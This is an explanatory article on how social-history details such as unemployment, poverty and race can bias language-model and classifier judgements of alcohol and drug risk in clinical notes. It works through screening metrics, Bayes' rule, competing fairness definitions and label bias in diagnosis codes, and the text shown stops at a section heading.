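# Bias in language-model assessment of clinical notes: how social-history details affect alcohol-use and other risk classifications

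## What is in a patient's social history, and how do models classify risk from it?

A clinical note is a free-text account that a doctor, nurse or social worker writes about a patient. Its social history section covers the patient's work, housing, relationships, and any use of alcohol, tobacco and drugs. Researchers have trained text classifiers and language models to read such notes and flag patients who may be drinking heavily, misusing drugs or facing some other risk. The line about drinking usually appears beside details such as a lost job or a rented room, and either can affect how a model interprets the other. This influence can be a fair use of evidence or a bias, depending on the case.

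Hospitals have a practical reason to want these systems, because screening by questionnaire takes staff time. At Rush University Medical Center in Chicago, staff completed it for only 54% of hospitalisations in 2020 (Afshar, Sharma and colleagues, 2022, *Development and multimodal validation of a substance misuse algorithm*). Fewer than 10% of people who might benefit from treatment for alcohol use disorder, which is diagnosed when drinking causes a defined number of symptoms or harms, ever receive it (Moniz-Lewis, Kirouac and colleagues, 2025, *Perspective on Using Artificial Intelligence in Alcohol Research and Treatment*).

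### An invented note

The note below is invented, but an emergency department might produce one much like it.

> Man, 52. Two days of upper abdominal pain with nausea, no fever. Social history: recently laid off from a warehouse job. Lives alone. Social drinker. Quit smoking ten years ago. No drug use.

The layoff and the living arrangement are social details, meaning single mentions of employment, housing, income, insurance, family situation or something similar. Real notes contain many of them. *Exploring the Patient's Lifeworld* (2026), a study of how physicians describe patients in records, quotes entries such as "unemployed" and "currently living in a tent in the woods", and templates with fields for "Occupation:" and "Lives with:".

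"Social drinker" is an uninformative entry in a clinical note because it could mean two glasses of wine at a wedding or six pints every Friday. *An Analysis of Free-Text Alcohol Use Documentation in the Electronic Health Record* (Chen and Garcia-Webb, 2014) examined 500 alcohol entries from the social-history module of one record system. Clinicians typed comments mostly because the form's fixed fields could not express how often a patient drank. Yet the comments were often vague too, with 61% conveying "occasional" use, 13% daily use and 12% weekly use.

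A study at an Oslo hospital is a better test because the researchers screened patients themselves and kept the results from staff. Gamboa, Kabashi and colleagues (2025), in *Missed opportunities*, examined what physicians had written about 548 patients whose answers put them above low-risk drinking. Physicians had recorded both quantity and frequency for 43.2% of them; a phrase like "drinks moderately" counted as incomplete. Discharge records were much worse than admission records, with 18.6% giving a complete description and 56.9% not mentioning alcohol. This is only one hospital, but the finding should worry the many researchers who build models on discharge summaries.

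### Four tasks

A developer could set a model four quite different tasks with this note.

Extraction means reporting what is written in the note. For the invented man, the right answer is "current drinker, amount not stated". *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records* (2025) uses an extraction scheme that records alcohol status as current, past or none, with separate slots for amount, frequency and duration. The layoff has no bearing on any of these, so a model that changes its answer when the job line changes has made a mistake.

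Language models are also used to extract social details from notes. In *Large Language Models to Identify Social Determinants of Health*, Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2023) labelled sentences from 800 cancer-clinic notes for employment, housing, transport, parental status, relationships and social support. They also marked mentions as "adverse" if they could create a need for social-work help, a category that includes unemployment and being single. The invented man's layoff is easy to label, but "lives alone" is harder because he may have a partner and brothers nearby.

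Identifying a current condition requires going beyond what the note states. This note doesn't state whether the man has unhealthy alcohol use, which means drinking above a screening threshold and ranges from risky drinking to alcohol use disorder. The model has to infer the answer from whatever is in the note, including the abdominal pain. He either has the condition or doesn't, but confirming which requires information from outside the note.

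A model can also predict a future event, such as whether a patient will go into alcohol withdrawal on the ward. *Development of the Alcohol Use Disorders Identification Test-Consumption (AUDIT-C) Score* (2026) uses a questionnaire rather than a text model to predict withdrawal in trauma patients, and cites withdrawal rates of 0.8% to 0.9% in that population. Such a prediction can be checked against what later happens, although treatment in the meantime may change the outcome.

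Other questions require judgment, such as how urgent a patient's case is, whether to order a blood alcohol test, and whether the patient needs a referral. The chart doesn't settle these, and competent clinicians may disagree. Researchers can compare the model's answers with those of a panel of doctors, or compare the answers it gives for two slightly different notes.

### AUDIT and the question of who counts as a case

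To grade a model on current drinking problems, researchers need a reference standard, an independent way to determine who has the condition. The best-known one for alcohol is the Alcohol Use Disorders Identification Test, or AUDIT, a ten-question screen from the World Health Organization. Its manual, *The Alcohol Use Disorders Identification Test* (Babor, Higgins-Biddle and colleagues, 2001), describes the questions. Three cover how often the person drinks, how much, and how often heavily. Three cover signs of dependence: impaired control, drinking that takes priority over other things, and morning drinking. The last four cover guilt, blackouts, injuries and other people's concern. None of the questions covers whether the person has a job, a home or a partner.

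Each answer on the AUDIT questionnaire scores 0 to 4, for a maximum of 40. The usual cut-off is 8, and scores of 20 or above suggest possible dependence. *Development of the Alcohol Use Disorders Identification Test (AUDIT)* (Saunders, Aasland and colleagues, 1993) reports that in the original six-country project, 92% of people diagnosed with hazardous or harmful drinking scored 8 or more, and 94% of those with non-hazardous consumption scored below 8. Hazardous drinking raises the risk of harm even if the drinker has no disorder yet. Harmful drinking has already damaged physical or mental health.

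Clinics short of time often use AUDIT-C, the first three questions of AUDIT. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Draft Recommendation Statement* (2025) lists it among the suitable brief screens and tells clinicians to follow a positive result with a fuller assessment. A positive screen is not a diagnosis. For alcohol use disorder, the American psychiatric manual DSM-5 requires at least two of eleven symptoms. One of these is drinking that interferes with home and family or causes trouble at work or school, so the invented man's layoff could matter if drinking had led to it, but the note doesn't suggest that it did.

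Cut-offs also vary between studies. Afshar and colleagues counted women as cases from a score of 5 and men from 8, so a woman who scores 6 has "alcohol misuse" in their data but not under the manual's standard threshold. Everyday labels match the scores only loosely. In *Completeness and validity of alcohol recording in general practice within the UK*, Mansfield, Crellin and colleagues (2019) found that patients whose general practitioner had recorded them as a "heavy drinker" had a median AUDIT score of 6 on the same day, which is below the standard cut-off. Part of the mismatch may be due to patients playing down their drinking, which affects every self-reported measure, including AUDIT.

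### Three kinds of system

The older design turns a note into medical concept codes and classifies the codes. SMART-AI, built by Afshar and colleagues, works this way. Software scans the notes from the first 24 hours of a hospital stay for diseases, symptoms, body sites, medications and procedures, and replaces each term with a code from a standard vocabulary. Substance misuse and a family history of it have different codes, so the classifier can tell them apart. A neural network then learns which patterns among some 37,000 codes are associated with a positive AUDIT or drug screen, and it outputs separate probabilities for alcohol, opioid and other drug misuse. The screening scores were stored in a different part of the record, so the network could not simply read them from the notes. A phrase such as "recently laid off" does not fit neatly into any of the categories the software looks for,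 so it may get no code, in which case the classifier does not receive it.

A fine-tuned encoder classifies a note directly from its words. An encoder is a neural network that turns text into numbers, with each word's numbers depending on the words around it. Fine-tuning means training an existing encoder further on labelled examples of one task. In *One Third of Alcohol Use Disorder Diagnoses are Missed by ICD Coding*, Mercurio, Garcia and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned ClinicalBERT, an encoder already trained on large amounts of clinical text, to detect alcohol use disorder in discharge summaries.

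Because ClinicalBERT can take in only about 318 words at once, each summary was split into segments, and every segment was given the patient's overall label. If a patient has been diagnosed with alcohol use disorder, a segment that mentions only a layoff and an empty flat is still used in training as an example of the disorder. The model could therefore learn to treat layoffs and empty flats as signs of it.

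To score a whole patient, the method combines the highest segment score, P_max, with the average, P_mean:

p = (P_max + P_mean × n/c) / (1 + n/c)

Here n is the number of segments and c is a constant that the researchers tune. Suppose c is 2, the highest score is 0.9 and the average is 0.3. A four-segment summary then scores 0.50 and a twenty-segment one scores about 0.35, so a single high-scoring segment counts for less in a longer summary.

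Prompted language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, need no further training. The user writes an instruction, sometimes adds a few worked examples, pastes in the note and reads the reply. Guevara and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, prompted this way, with models they had fine-tuned, and the fine-tuned models were better at finding social details. They ran the GPT models on artificial sentences because they could not send patient data to them. Much stronger models have since replaced these 2023 ones, so the ranking may not hold. Unlike SMART-AI, which can answer three questions, a prompted model will answer any question about the man with abdominal pain, including ones that nobody has tested it on.

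Much of this research uses MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a public database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Mercurio and colleagues used the MIMIC-III version, which covers 46,520 patients admitted to critical care between 2001 and 2012 and includes their notes, laboratory results, medications and diagnosis codes. Nobody gave these patients an AUDIT for the study, so the researchers used the hospital's diagnosis codes as training labels. MIMIC-III is useful, but it covers only very sick people in one American city more than a decade ago, which is a narrow base for general claims. Guevara and colleagues' models performed worse on MIMIC-III notes than on notes from their own cancer clinics.

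### Counting the errors

Suppose a model screens 1,000 hospital patients, 100 of whom have unhealthy alcohol use. That share is realistic, since *Validation of the alcohol use disorders identification test in a Danish hospital setting* (2025) found hazardous drinking in 10.7% of patients in a gastroenterology department. The model's results are made up for the example.

| | Has unhealthy alcohol use | Does not | Total |
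|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Model does not flag | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Five measures come out of this table:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false negative rate is the share of patients with the condition whom it misses: 20 of 100, or 20%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it correctly leaves alone: 855 of 900, or 95%.
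- The false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom it flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of flagged patients who have the condition: 80 of 125, or 64%.

More than a third of the flags are wrong, even with a 5% false positive rate, because patients without the condition outnumber those with it nine to one. If only 60 of the 1,000 patients had the condition, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 48 correct flags and 47 wrong ones. Positive predictive value can therefore differ between two groups of patients even when the model has the same sensitivity and specificity for both, which is one reason definitions of fairness conflict.

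For alcohol misuse in 2020, SMART-AI had a sensitivity of 77%, a specificity of 99% and a positive predictive value of 68%, and it produced 39 alerts per 1,000 patients. The ClinicalBERT model had a precision of 90% and a recall of 65%, measured against diagnosis codes. These figures don't show which model is better, because the patients and the reference standards both differ. A false positive can leave a patient with a stigmatising label, while a false negative can miss someone who is about to go into withdrawal, which can be fatal.

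### Changing one detail

Error rates can show that a model does worse for one group, but they are poor evidence of why. If a hospital finds a higher false positive rate among unemployed patients, the cause might be the word "unemployed", liver disease, age, or the way doctors write about people without work.

A counterfactual edit tests the cause more directly. In the invented note, we can replace "recently laid off from a warehouse job" with "works in a warehouse", leave every other word alone and run the model on both versions. If it classifies the first man as at high risk of alcohol misuse and the second as at low risk, the employment line made the difference. Guevara and colleagues did this with race, ethnicity and gender. They used GPT-4 to add descriptors to artificial sentences, so that "widower" became "Hispanic widower", and checked the results by hand. The correct social-history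 labels stayed the same, so any change in a model's output was an error. ChatGPT's answers changed more often than those of the fine-tuned models.

A single changed answer proves little, because a prompted model can give different answers to the same note on two runs. An edit also shows only that a detail influenced the answer. Whether it should have depends on the task, and this can be hard to judge for a prediction or a triage decision. It helps to include an edit that ought to matter, such as changing "social drinker" to "drinks a bottle of vodka a day". If neither this edit nor the layoff changes the model's answer, the model is not using the social history at all, so it is not unbiased in any useful sense.

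## When is a social detail evidence, and when is using it a bias?

Suppose a model rates a man as less likely to have a drinking problem when his note is changed from "recently laid off" to "works in a warehouse". The model has used his employment status as evidence, which could be reasonable. If people without work have more drinking problems, ignoring the layoff means losing relevant information. Whether the model should use it depends on how strong the link is and what the model is being asked to do with it.

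### Work and drinking in surveys

The US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) runs a yearly household survey, the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, that classifies people by the symptoms they report. A person can therefore count as having a disorder without ever having seen a doctor about it. The latest total, for 2025, is 25.7 million people aged 12 or older with alcohol use disorder, according to SAMHSA's *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health*.

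The survey's 2022 tables show how drug use disorder, the equivalent diagnosis for drugs, varies with employment:

| Share with drug use disorder, 2022 | Aged 18–25 | Aged 26 or older | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time work | 20.5% | 7.9% | 9.4% |
| Part-time work | 18.6% | 9.9% | 12.3% |
| Unemployed | 21.5% | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| Outside the labour force | 14.7% | 8.2% | 8.8% |

Unemployed adults have about twice the rate of full-time workers, but nearly all of that gap comes from people over 25, so being unemployed is almost no evidence of higher risk in a 22-year-old. The last row includes retired people, students, carers and disabled people, who as a group have a slightly lower rate than full-time workers. A clinical note that reads "not working" could describe any of them.

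The link with unemployment looks weaker for alcohol. In an older round of the same survey, 17% of unemployed people and 9% of full-time workers had a substance use disorder, including alcohol use disorders, according to *17% of Unemployed Workers Have Substance Use Disorder*. But 2004 figures in *Current, Binge, and Heavy Alcohol Use among Adults Aged 18 or Older* show that unemployed people were less likely than full-time workers to drink at all (56.6% against 61.3%) and only somewhat more likely to binge (34.0% against 29.2%).

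Other social details, such as poverty and public insurance, were not linked to higher rates of alcohol use disorder in the 2022 US figures. The US Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion's *Reduce the proportion of people who had alcohol use disorder* reports a rate of 10.5% among people below the poverty line and 11.2% among those with incomes at least four times the poverty line. The rate was 10.9% among people with public insurance, 12.3% among those with private insurance, and 13.3% among the uninsured. Adults who had never married had a rate of 16.3%, compared with 9.7% for those with a spouse or live-in partner, but age may explain part of that gap, because never-married people are often young and young adults have high rates.

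Substance use disorders, taken together, are more common among adults in poverty. SAMHSA's *Substance Use Disorder in the Past Year* (2025) reports a rate of 22.2% for them and 16.8% for adults at twice the poverty level or above. These data give some support to a model that treats poverty as a sign of drug problems, but very little to one that treats it as a sign of alcohol problems. The survey also excludes homeless people who are not in shelters, so it can't be used to judge how strongly "living in a tent" indicates either problem.

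### Which causes which?

Losing a job could lead someone to drink less, because they have less money for alcohol, or more, because they have more time to drink it. Michael French, a University of Miami researcher whose work NNED (2013) summarised, describes both effects and found that the extra time has the larger one, so drinking rises when the unemployment rate does.

Drinking can also cause people to lose their jobs. Movendi International's *Alcohol Use Disorder Linked to Over 232 Million Missed Work Days* describes an analysis of the national survey for 2015 to 2019, in which people with alcohol use disorder made up 9.3% of full-time workers but accounted for 14.1% of absences. Missing work could lead to dismissal. A third factor, such as depression or chronic pain, could instead cause both the drinking and the job loss. A survey that asks about work and alcohol at the same time will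 show an association in all of these cases.

A model can use an association to predict without knowing its cause, but the cause determines where the association will hold. Suppose unemployment is associated with heavy drinking mostly because heavy drinkers get fired. If the man in the invented note was laid off because the whole warehouse closed, the layoff would be no evidence about his drinking, since his sober colleagues lost their jobs too. If instead unemployment leads to drinking over months, a recent layoff is weak evidence because the drinking would not have had time to develop. A model trained on one hospital's notes from ordinary years cannot separate these cases, and its predictions could be badly wrong in a recession.

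### What a layoff is worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose 10% of patients have alcohol use disorder, and that 20% of patients with the disorder are unemployed, against 8% of the rest. Writing D for the disorder and U for unemployment:

P(D | U) = P(U | D) × P(D) / [P(U | D) × P(D) + P(U | not D) × P(not D)]

= (0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.08 × 0.90)

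= 0.02 / 0.092 ≈ 0.22

Among 10,000 patients, 1,000 would have the disorder, and 200 of those would be unemployed. Of the other 9,000, 720 would be unemployed. So 200 of the 920 unemployed patients, or about 22%, would have the disorder.

So unemployment more than doubles the probability of the disorder, which makes it evidence. But a rule that flagged every unemployed patient would be wrong about 78% of them, and it would miss the 800 of the 1,000 cases that are among patients who aren't unemployed.

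The strength of the evidence is measured by the likelihood ratio, which here is 20% divided by 8%, or 2.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that unemployment provides no information. The 2022 survey figures imply a ratio of about 2 for drug use disorder among all adults and about 1.2 among those aged 18 to 25, so the example slightly overstates the strength of unemployment as evidence.

### Once someone has asked about the drinking

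The 22% applies when nothing else is known about the patient. Suppose all 10,000 patients fill in AUDIT, and it detects alcohol use disorder with the same 92% sensitivity and 94% specificity it had for hazardous or harmful drinking in its original trial. Then 1,460 patients screen positive, and 920 of them, or 63%, have the disorder.

If we already know someone's screening result, also knowing whether they are unemployed might not help at all. In the table below, about 21% of people who screen positive and about 7% of people who screen negative are unemployed, whether or not they have the disorder.

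| | With the disorder | Without it | Share with the disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive screen, unemployed | 194 | 114 | 63% |
| Positive screen, not unemployed | 726 | 426 | 63% |
| Negative screen, unemployed | 6 | 606 | 1% |
| Negative screen, not unemployed | 74 | 7,854 | 1% |

As before, 200 unemployed patients have the disorder and 720 don't, so unemployment alone still raises the probability to 22%. But among patients with the same AUDIT result, unemployment doesn't change the probability. In this example, unemployment was informative only because it went with heavier drinking, which AUDIT measures directly. Unemployment would likewise add nothing to a note that gives a quantity, such as a bottle of vodka a day.

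A model can get this wrong by counting the same evidence twice. If it started from the 63% given by the positive screen and then applied the full ratio of 2.5 for unemployment, it would reach 81%, but the right answer is still 63%.

Real patients won't fit the table exactly. Some understate their drinking, so unemployment could add a little information that the score missed. A developer could measure how much by comparing employed and unemployed patients with the same score. Without such a check, there is little reason to let employment status change an estimate that already rests on a good drinking history.

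### The task decides

In extraction, the 22% is irrelevant because the model only has to report what the note contains. If the model changes "amount not stated" to "heavy drinker" because of the layoff, it has made an error, even if the man does drink heavily.

Screening allows more use of social details, because a flag leads only to a conversation. A hospital that can't question everyone could sensibly start with patients at higher risk, and a layoff might move someone up the list. I would still be wary of letting a social detail take anyone off the list.

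In the 2022 survey, 44% of adults with drug use disorder worked full-time and only 8% were unemployed, so skipping people with steady jobs would mean missing many cases.

Unemployment alone doesn't justify recording a diagnosis of alcohol use disorder. It isn't a symptom of the disorder, and problems at work count toward the diagnosis only if the note links them to drinking. A model that records the diagnosis based on a 22% probability will be wrong for 78 of every 100 such patients, and the next doctor to read the chart may not know that the entry was a guess.

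For some predictions, social details can describe a direct cause of the outcome. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues study who drops out of medication treatment for opioid addiction. They list unstable housing, poor transport and work constraints among the known reasons. Someone who can't get to the clinic will miss appointments, so a note about poor transport describes an obstacle to treatment, and one the clinic could address.

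### Four definitions of fairness

The discussion so far has concerned a single patient, but most formal definitions of fairness compare groups, and bias in clinical models usually means that a model performs worse for one group than another. Keeling (2023) argues in *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine* that language models add another kind of bias, which comes from associations between words. Keeling's example is GPT-3, an early language model, which continued the phrase "two Muslims walked into a" with violence in 66 of 100 attempts. A clinical model could have learned a similar association between "unemployed" and "drunk" from internet text, without any basis in hospital data.

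In the formulas below, Y = 1 means the patient has the condition, Ŷ = 1 means the model flags the patient, R is the model's risk score, and A is the patient's group, with a and b as two possible groups.

Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

It does not depend on who has the condition. This makes it suitable when groups should receive something equally, such as an offer of screening, but poorly suited to diagnosis.

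Equalized odds requires the same error rates in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

For y = 1, this means equal sensitivity, and for y = 0, equal false positive rates. A looser version, called equal opportunity, requires only equal sensitivity.

Calibration within groups requires a risk score to mean the same thing for everyone:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b) = r

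If the model gives 100 unemployed patients a risk of 30% each, about 30 of them should have the condition, and the same should hold for 100 employed patients with the same predicted risk.

Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, is about individuals. It requires that the prediction for a person would have been the same had that person belonged to another group:

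P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←b) = y | X = x, A = a)

X is everything else known about the person, and Ŷ(A←b) is the prediction the model would have made if the person's group had been b. The equation must hold for every possible prediction y and every group b.

Counterfactual fairness is more demanding than a counterfactual edit, which changes one phrase in a note and leaves the rest alone. If the man had belonged to another racial group, he might have had a different job, address and insurer, and the definition requires all of those to change with his race. A model can therefore pass the edit test for race and still fail counterfactual fairness if it relies on an employment history partly shaped by discrimination. But testing for counterfactual fairness requires a causal model of how race affects employment, housing and drinking, and people can disagree about that model without data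 to settle it.

### Why equal error rates and calibration conflict

Even a good model generally can't meet all of these definitions at once. In another invented example, 20% of 1,000 unemployed patients and 10% of 3,000 employed patients have alcohol use disorder. The model gives each patient a risk of either 80% or 5% and flags those at 80%.

| | Unemployed | Employed |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 3,000 |
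| Patients with the disorder | 200 | 300 |
| Scored 80%: with / without the disorder | 160 / 40 | 160 / 40 |
| Scored 5%: with / without the disorder | 40 / 760 | 140 / 2,660 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 47% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 1.5% |

The score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, since 80% of the patients scored at 80% have the disorder, as do 5% of those scored at 5%. Yet the model misses nearly half of the employed patients with the disorder and only a fifth of the unemployed patients with it. Among patients without the disorder, the model is more than three times as likely to wrongly flag those who are unemployed as those who are employed.

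Suppose the developer now equalises the error rates, so that in both groups the model catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of patients without the disorder. Among employed patients, it flags 240 with the disorder and 135 without, so 64% of its flags are correct. Among unemployed patients, 80% are still correct. A doctor who sees a flag would have to check whether the patient is employed to know how likely the flag is to be correct.

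The arithmetic behind this is short. If p is the share of a group with the condition, PPV is positive predictive value (the share of flags that are right), FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the false negative rate, then:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If a classifier has the same positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who have the condition) and the same false negative rate (the share of patients with the condition whom it misses) in two groups, but the condition is more common in one group, then its false positive rates for the two groups must differ. Keeling notes, citing a 2017 proof by Alexandra Chouldechova, that this holds unless prediction is perfect. A similar result holds for continuous risk scores.

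Demographic parity works no better here. The calibrated model flags 20% of unemployed patients and under 7% of employed ones. To reach parity by flagging 20% of employed patients, it would have to flag 600 of them, at least half wrongly, because only 300 have the disorder.

The size of the conflict depends on how far apart the base rates are. Rates of alcohol use disorder differ so little by income (10.5% and 11.2%) that a model could come close to satisfying everyone. It would then be hard to justify a large gap in error rates between rich and poor patients by the difference in base rates.

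When equalized odds and calibration conflict sharply, someone has to decide which errors matter more. Wang and colleagues compared error rates because, in their setting, a false negative means a missed chance to help and a false positive means needless monitoring. That seems right for a tool used to decide who gets follow-up. For a risk percentage that a doctor reads and weighs, calibration matters more. Both measures can mislead if the records used for the outcome Y are wrong, for example because doctors diagnose some groups more readily than others.

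### Should proxies be removed?

A proxy is a detail that gives information about another attribute, as insurance type does about income. Removing race from a note doesn't remove what the patient's neighbourhood, job and insurer reveal about it. Some people would therefore remove the proxies too, but others think this makes models worse for the patients it is meant to protect.

The best argument for removing a social detail is that the errors from using it fall disproportionately on the people it describes. If a model treats unemployment as a sign of alcohol use disorder, it will wrongly flag unemployed people who drink little, and they can avoid this only by finding a job. A false label may follow them to every later appointment. Using the detail also has little benefit if someone can ask about drinking directly. Defending the detail as evidence assumes that the model gives it the right weight,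 but a language model that learned its associations from general text may not. A model that treats poverty as a sign of drinking, for example, relies on a link that barely appears in the national survey.

The best argument for keeping proxies is that leaving them out can cause errors that also harm disadvantaged people. A model without the information that a patient has no transport will underestimate the risk of missed treatment, and the patient may not be offered a lift to the clinic. Leaving out group membership can also distort predictions. In SAMHSA's pooled figures for 2022 to 2024, the rate of substance use disorder was slightly lower among Hispanic adults (17.2%) than White adults (18.5%), but after adjustment for age, sex, education, poverty and location, Hispanic adults had 0.7 times the odds of White adults. A model that used a patient's poverty and age but not ethnicity would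 tend to overestimate the risk for Hispanic patients.

The outcome that a model learns to predict can also be a proxy, and deleting words from the input won't fix this. Keeling describes a US program that chose patients for extra care using a model that predicted health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same risk score and qualify for extra care.

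The case for removing social details is stronger when a model judges whether someone has a drinking problem now, because a few questions about alcohol can replace a guess based on those details. There is more reason to keep them when the goal is to predict who will need help to stay in treatment, since questions about alcohol won't reveal that a patient has no way to reach the clinic. Experiments are needed to measure what is lost in practice when the details are deleted. A hospital could also keep them in the record and withhold them only from the model that classifies drinking, so that a social worker still learns about a patient's layoff.

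## Do the records that models learn from misstate who has a drinking problem?

A classifier trained on diagnosis codes learns which patients doctors diagnosed with alcohol use disorder, and those may not be the patients who have it. If doctors diagnose the disorder more readily in some groups than in others, the codes contain label bias, which is systematic error in the diagnoses or annotations that developers use to train or test a model. Developers usually calculate accuracy from the same codes, so accuracy figures won't reveal the bias.

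### Copying the doctors' mistakes

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 unemployed and 1,000 employed patients, and 100 people in each group have alcohol use disorder. Doctors record the diagnosis for 60 of the unemployed patients who have it but only 30 of the employed ones, perhaps because they ask unemployed patients more questions about alcohol. They never record it for anyone who doesn't have it.

Now compare two models. One reproduces the doctors' diagnoses exactly, and the other flags everyone who has the disorder and nobody else.

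| | Unemployed | Employed |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disorder | 100 | 100 |
| Patients with a recorded diagnosis | 60 | 30 |
| Copying model: sensitivity against the records | 100% | 100% |
| Copying model: sensitivity against the truth | 60% | 30% |
| Accurate model: precision against the records | 60% | 30% |
| Accurate model: precision against the truth | 100% | 100% |

Tested against the records, the copying model makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies equalized odds. The accurate model appears to have a false positive rate of 4% among unemployed patients (40 of 940) and 7% among employed ones (70 of 970). An auditor would conclude that the accurate model is biased against people with jobs, and a developer would wrongly choose the copying model.

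The copying model has also learned a false link between unemployment and the disorder. The disorder is equally common in employed and unemployed patients, but in the training data an unemployed patient is twice as likely to have a positive label. Collecting more records from the same hospital wouldn't help, since they would contain the same pattern.

This problem can affect the ClinicalBERT model described earlier, because its 90% precision was measured against diagnosis codes. SMART-AI was trained on patients' own answers to AUDIT and a drug screen, which avoids part of the problem.

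### Whom doctors miss

Moore, Bone and colleagues (1989), in *Prevalence, Detection, and Treatment of Alcoholism in Hospitalized Patients*, screened new admissions at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore for alcoholism (the usual term then) and checked which cases the patients' physicians had recognised. Physicians were less likely to recognise it in women and in patients with higher incomes, more education or private insurance. A model that treats a good job as a sign of sobriety may be repeating a mistake that doctors were already making in the 1980s.

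Williams, Fletcher and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Substance Use Disorder Diagnosis Rates From Electronic Health Record Data*, made a similar check against a better reference standard, a structured interview based on the DSM-5 criteria. Their interviewers phoned 5,995 outpatients of the Veterans Health Administration (VA), which provides health care to former members of the US military. The researchers then looked in these patients' records for diagnosis codes that clinicians had entered over the previous year.

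| | Disorder found by interview | Code in the record | Share of interview cases with a code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10.1% | 6.0% | 30.9% |
| Men | 10.4% | 6.3% | 31.5% |
| Women | 7.0% | 2.5% | 22.4% |
| Aged 18–34 | 22.4% | 6.9% | 23.7% |
| Black | 13.0% | 9.0% | 36.1% |
| Hispanic | 17.7% | 7.6% | 26.1% |
| White | 8.6% | 5.0% | 30.2% |

More than two thirds of the patients with alcohol use disorder had no code for it. The figures also imply that about half of the patients with a code did not meet the criteria in the interview. Some of those codes were probably wrong, but others were for people in remission, because the researchers included remission codes. A model trained on such codes would therefore learn partly about past drinking.

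The gap between men and women could be due to chance, as only 40 women in the sample had the disorder. The evidence for differences by race is stronger, though only about half of the people invited took part. Williams and colleagues did not compare patients by income or employment, so we can't tell from their study whether the Hopkins finding about richer patients still holds.

Some of the gaps may begin before diagnosis, if clinicians ask some groups about alcohol less than others. The Alcohol Research Group, a US research institute, reports that 61.2% of White survey respondents and 48.3% of Black respondents received good-quality screening. Among people who had drunk five or more drinks on one occasion and had public insurance and no education beyond high school, clinicians had asked only 24.5% how much they drank. If nobody asks, the note doesn't say how much the patient drinks, and a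 model has little to use except the patient's circumstances. Poorer patients may also get fewer questions and still be diagnosed more often, if doctors rely on impressions.

### Race and diagnosis among veterans

Groups can have different diagnosis rates simply because they drink different amounts. Vickers-Smith, Justice and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in the Diagnosis of Alcohol Use Disorder*, tried to rule this out in 700,012 Black, Hispanic and White veterans, 91% of them men, who had joined a genetic research cohort. They measured drinking by each veteran's highest AUDIT-C score between 2007 and 2019, and counted a veteran as diagnosed if the record held one inpatient code or two outpatient codes.

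Among the men, 33.5% of Black veterans, 24.9% of Hispanic veterans and 18.1% of White veterans had the diagnosis. After the researchers adjusted for AUDIT-C score, age, alcohol-related diseases, drug use disorder and mental illness, Black men still had higher odds of a diagnosis than White men at every score from 1 to 10, by between 23% and 109%. With 109% higher odds, a Black man would have a 34% chance of the diagnosis if an otherwise similar White man had a 20% chance. The gap was widest at a score of 4, the cut-off for men, where clinicians probably have the most room for judgement.

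Hispanic men had 20% to 32% higher odds than White men at scores of 2 to 4. The differences were smaller among women. At an average score, Black women had about 21% higher odds than White women, and Hispanic women's odds did not clearly differ from White women's.

Vickers-Smith and colleagues say their results strongly suggest racial and ethnic bias among clinicians. One of their better arguments is that alcohol-related cirrhosis, a liver disease that doctors diagnose largely from tests and scans, was about equally common in Black men (1.5%) and White men (1.4%). That is hard to explain if Black men were drinking far more. They also cite a national interview survey in which the order was reversed, with 33% of White, 23% of Hispanic and 22% of Black respondents ever having had alcohol use disorder. They couldn't tell whether clinicians were overdiagnosing Black veterans or underdiagnosing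 White ones, but thought a combination was most likely.

Bias may not explain the whole gap, because the same AUDIT-C score may not mean the same thing in both groups. In an earlier validation study that Vickers-Smith and colleagues cite, the usual cut-offs detected 95% of White men with unhealthy alcohol use or a disorder, but only 76% of such Black men. A Black man with a low score would then be more likely than a White man with the same score to have a problem the screen missed, and a clinician who diagnosed him might be right. Vickers-Smith and colleagues also had no data on symptoms, which define the disorder, or on poverty, which can make the same amount of drinking more harmful.

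The national survey is a weak comparison too, because veterans differ from the general population. When Williams and colleagues interviewed VA patients, they found the disorder in 13.0% of Black patients and 8.6% of White patients, so much of the gap in recorded diagnoses may be real. Their data also give some support to the charge of bias, because 4.9% of Black patients and 2.6% of White patients without the disorder had a code for it, although the differences across racial groups were not statistically significant.

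Adjusting for drug use disorder may have hidden some bias. In the cohort, 29.0% of Black men had this diagnosis, compared with 10.8% of White men. If clinicians also overdiagnose the disorder in Black men, adjusting for it removes part of the effect that the researchers were trying to measure.

### What changes when symptoms are known

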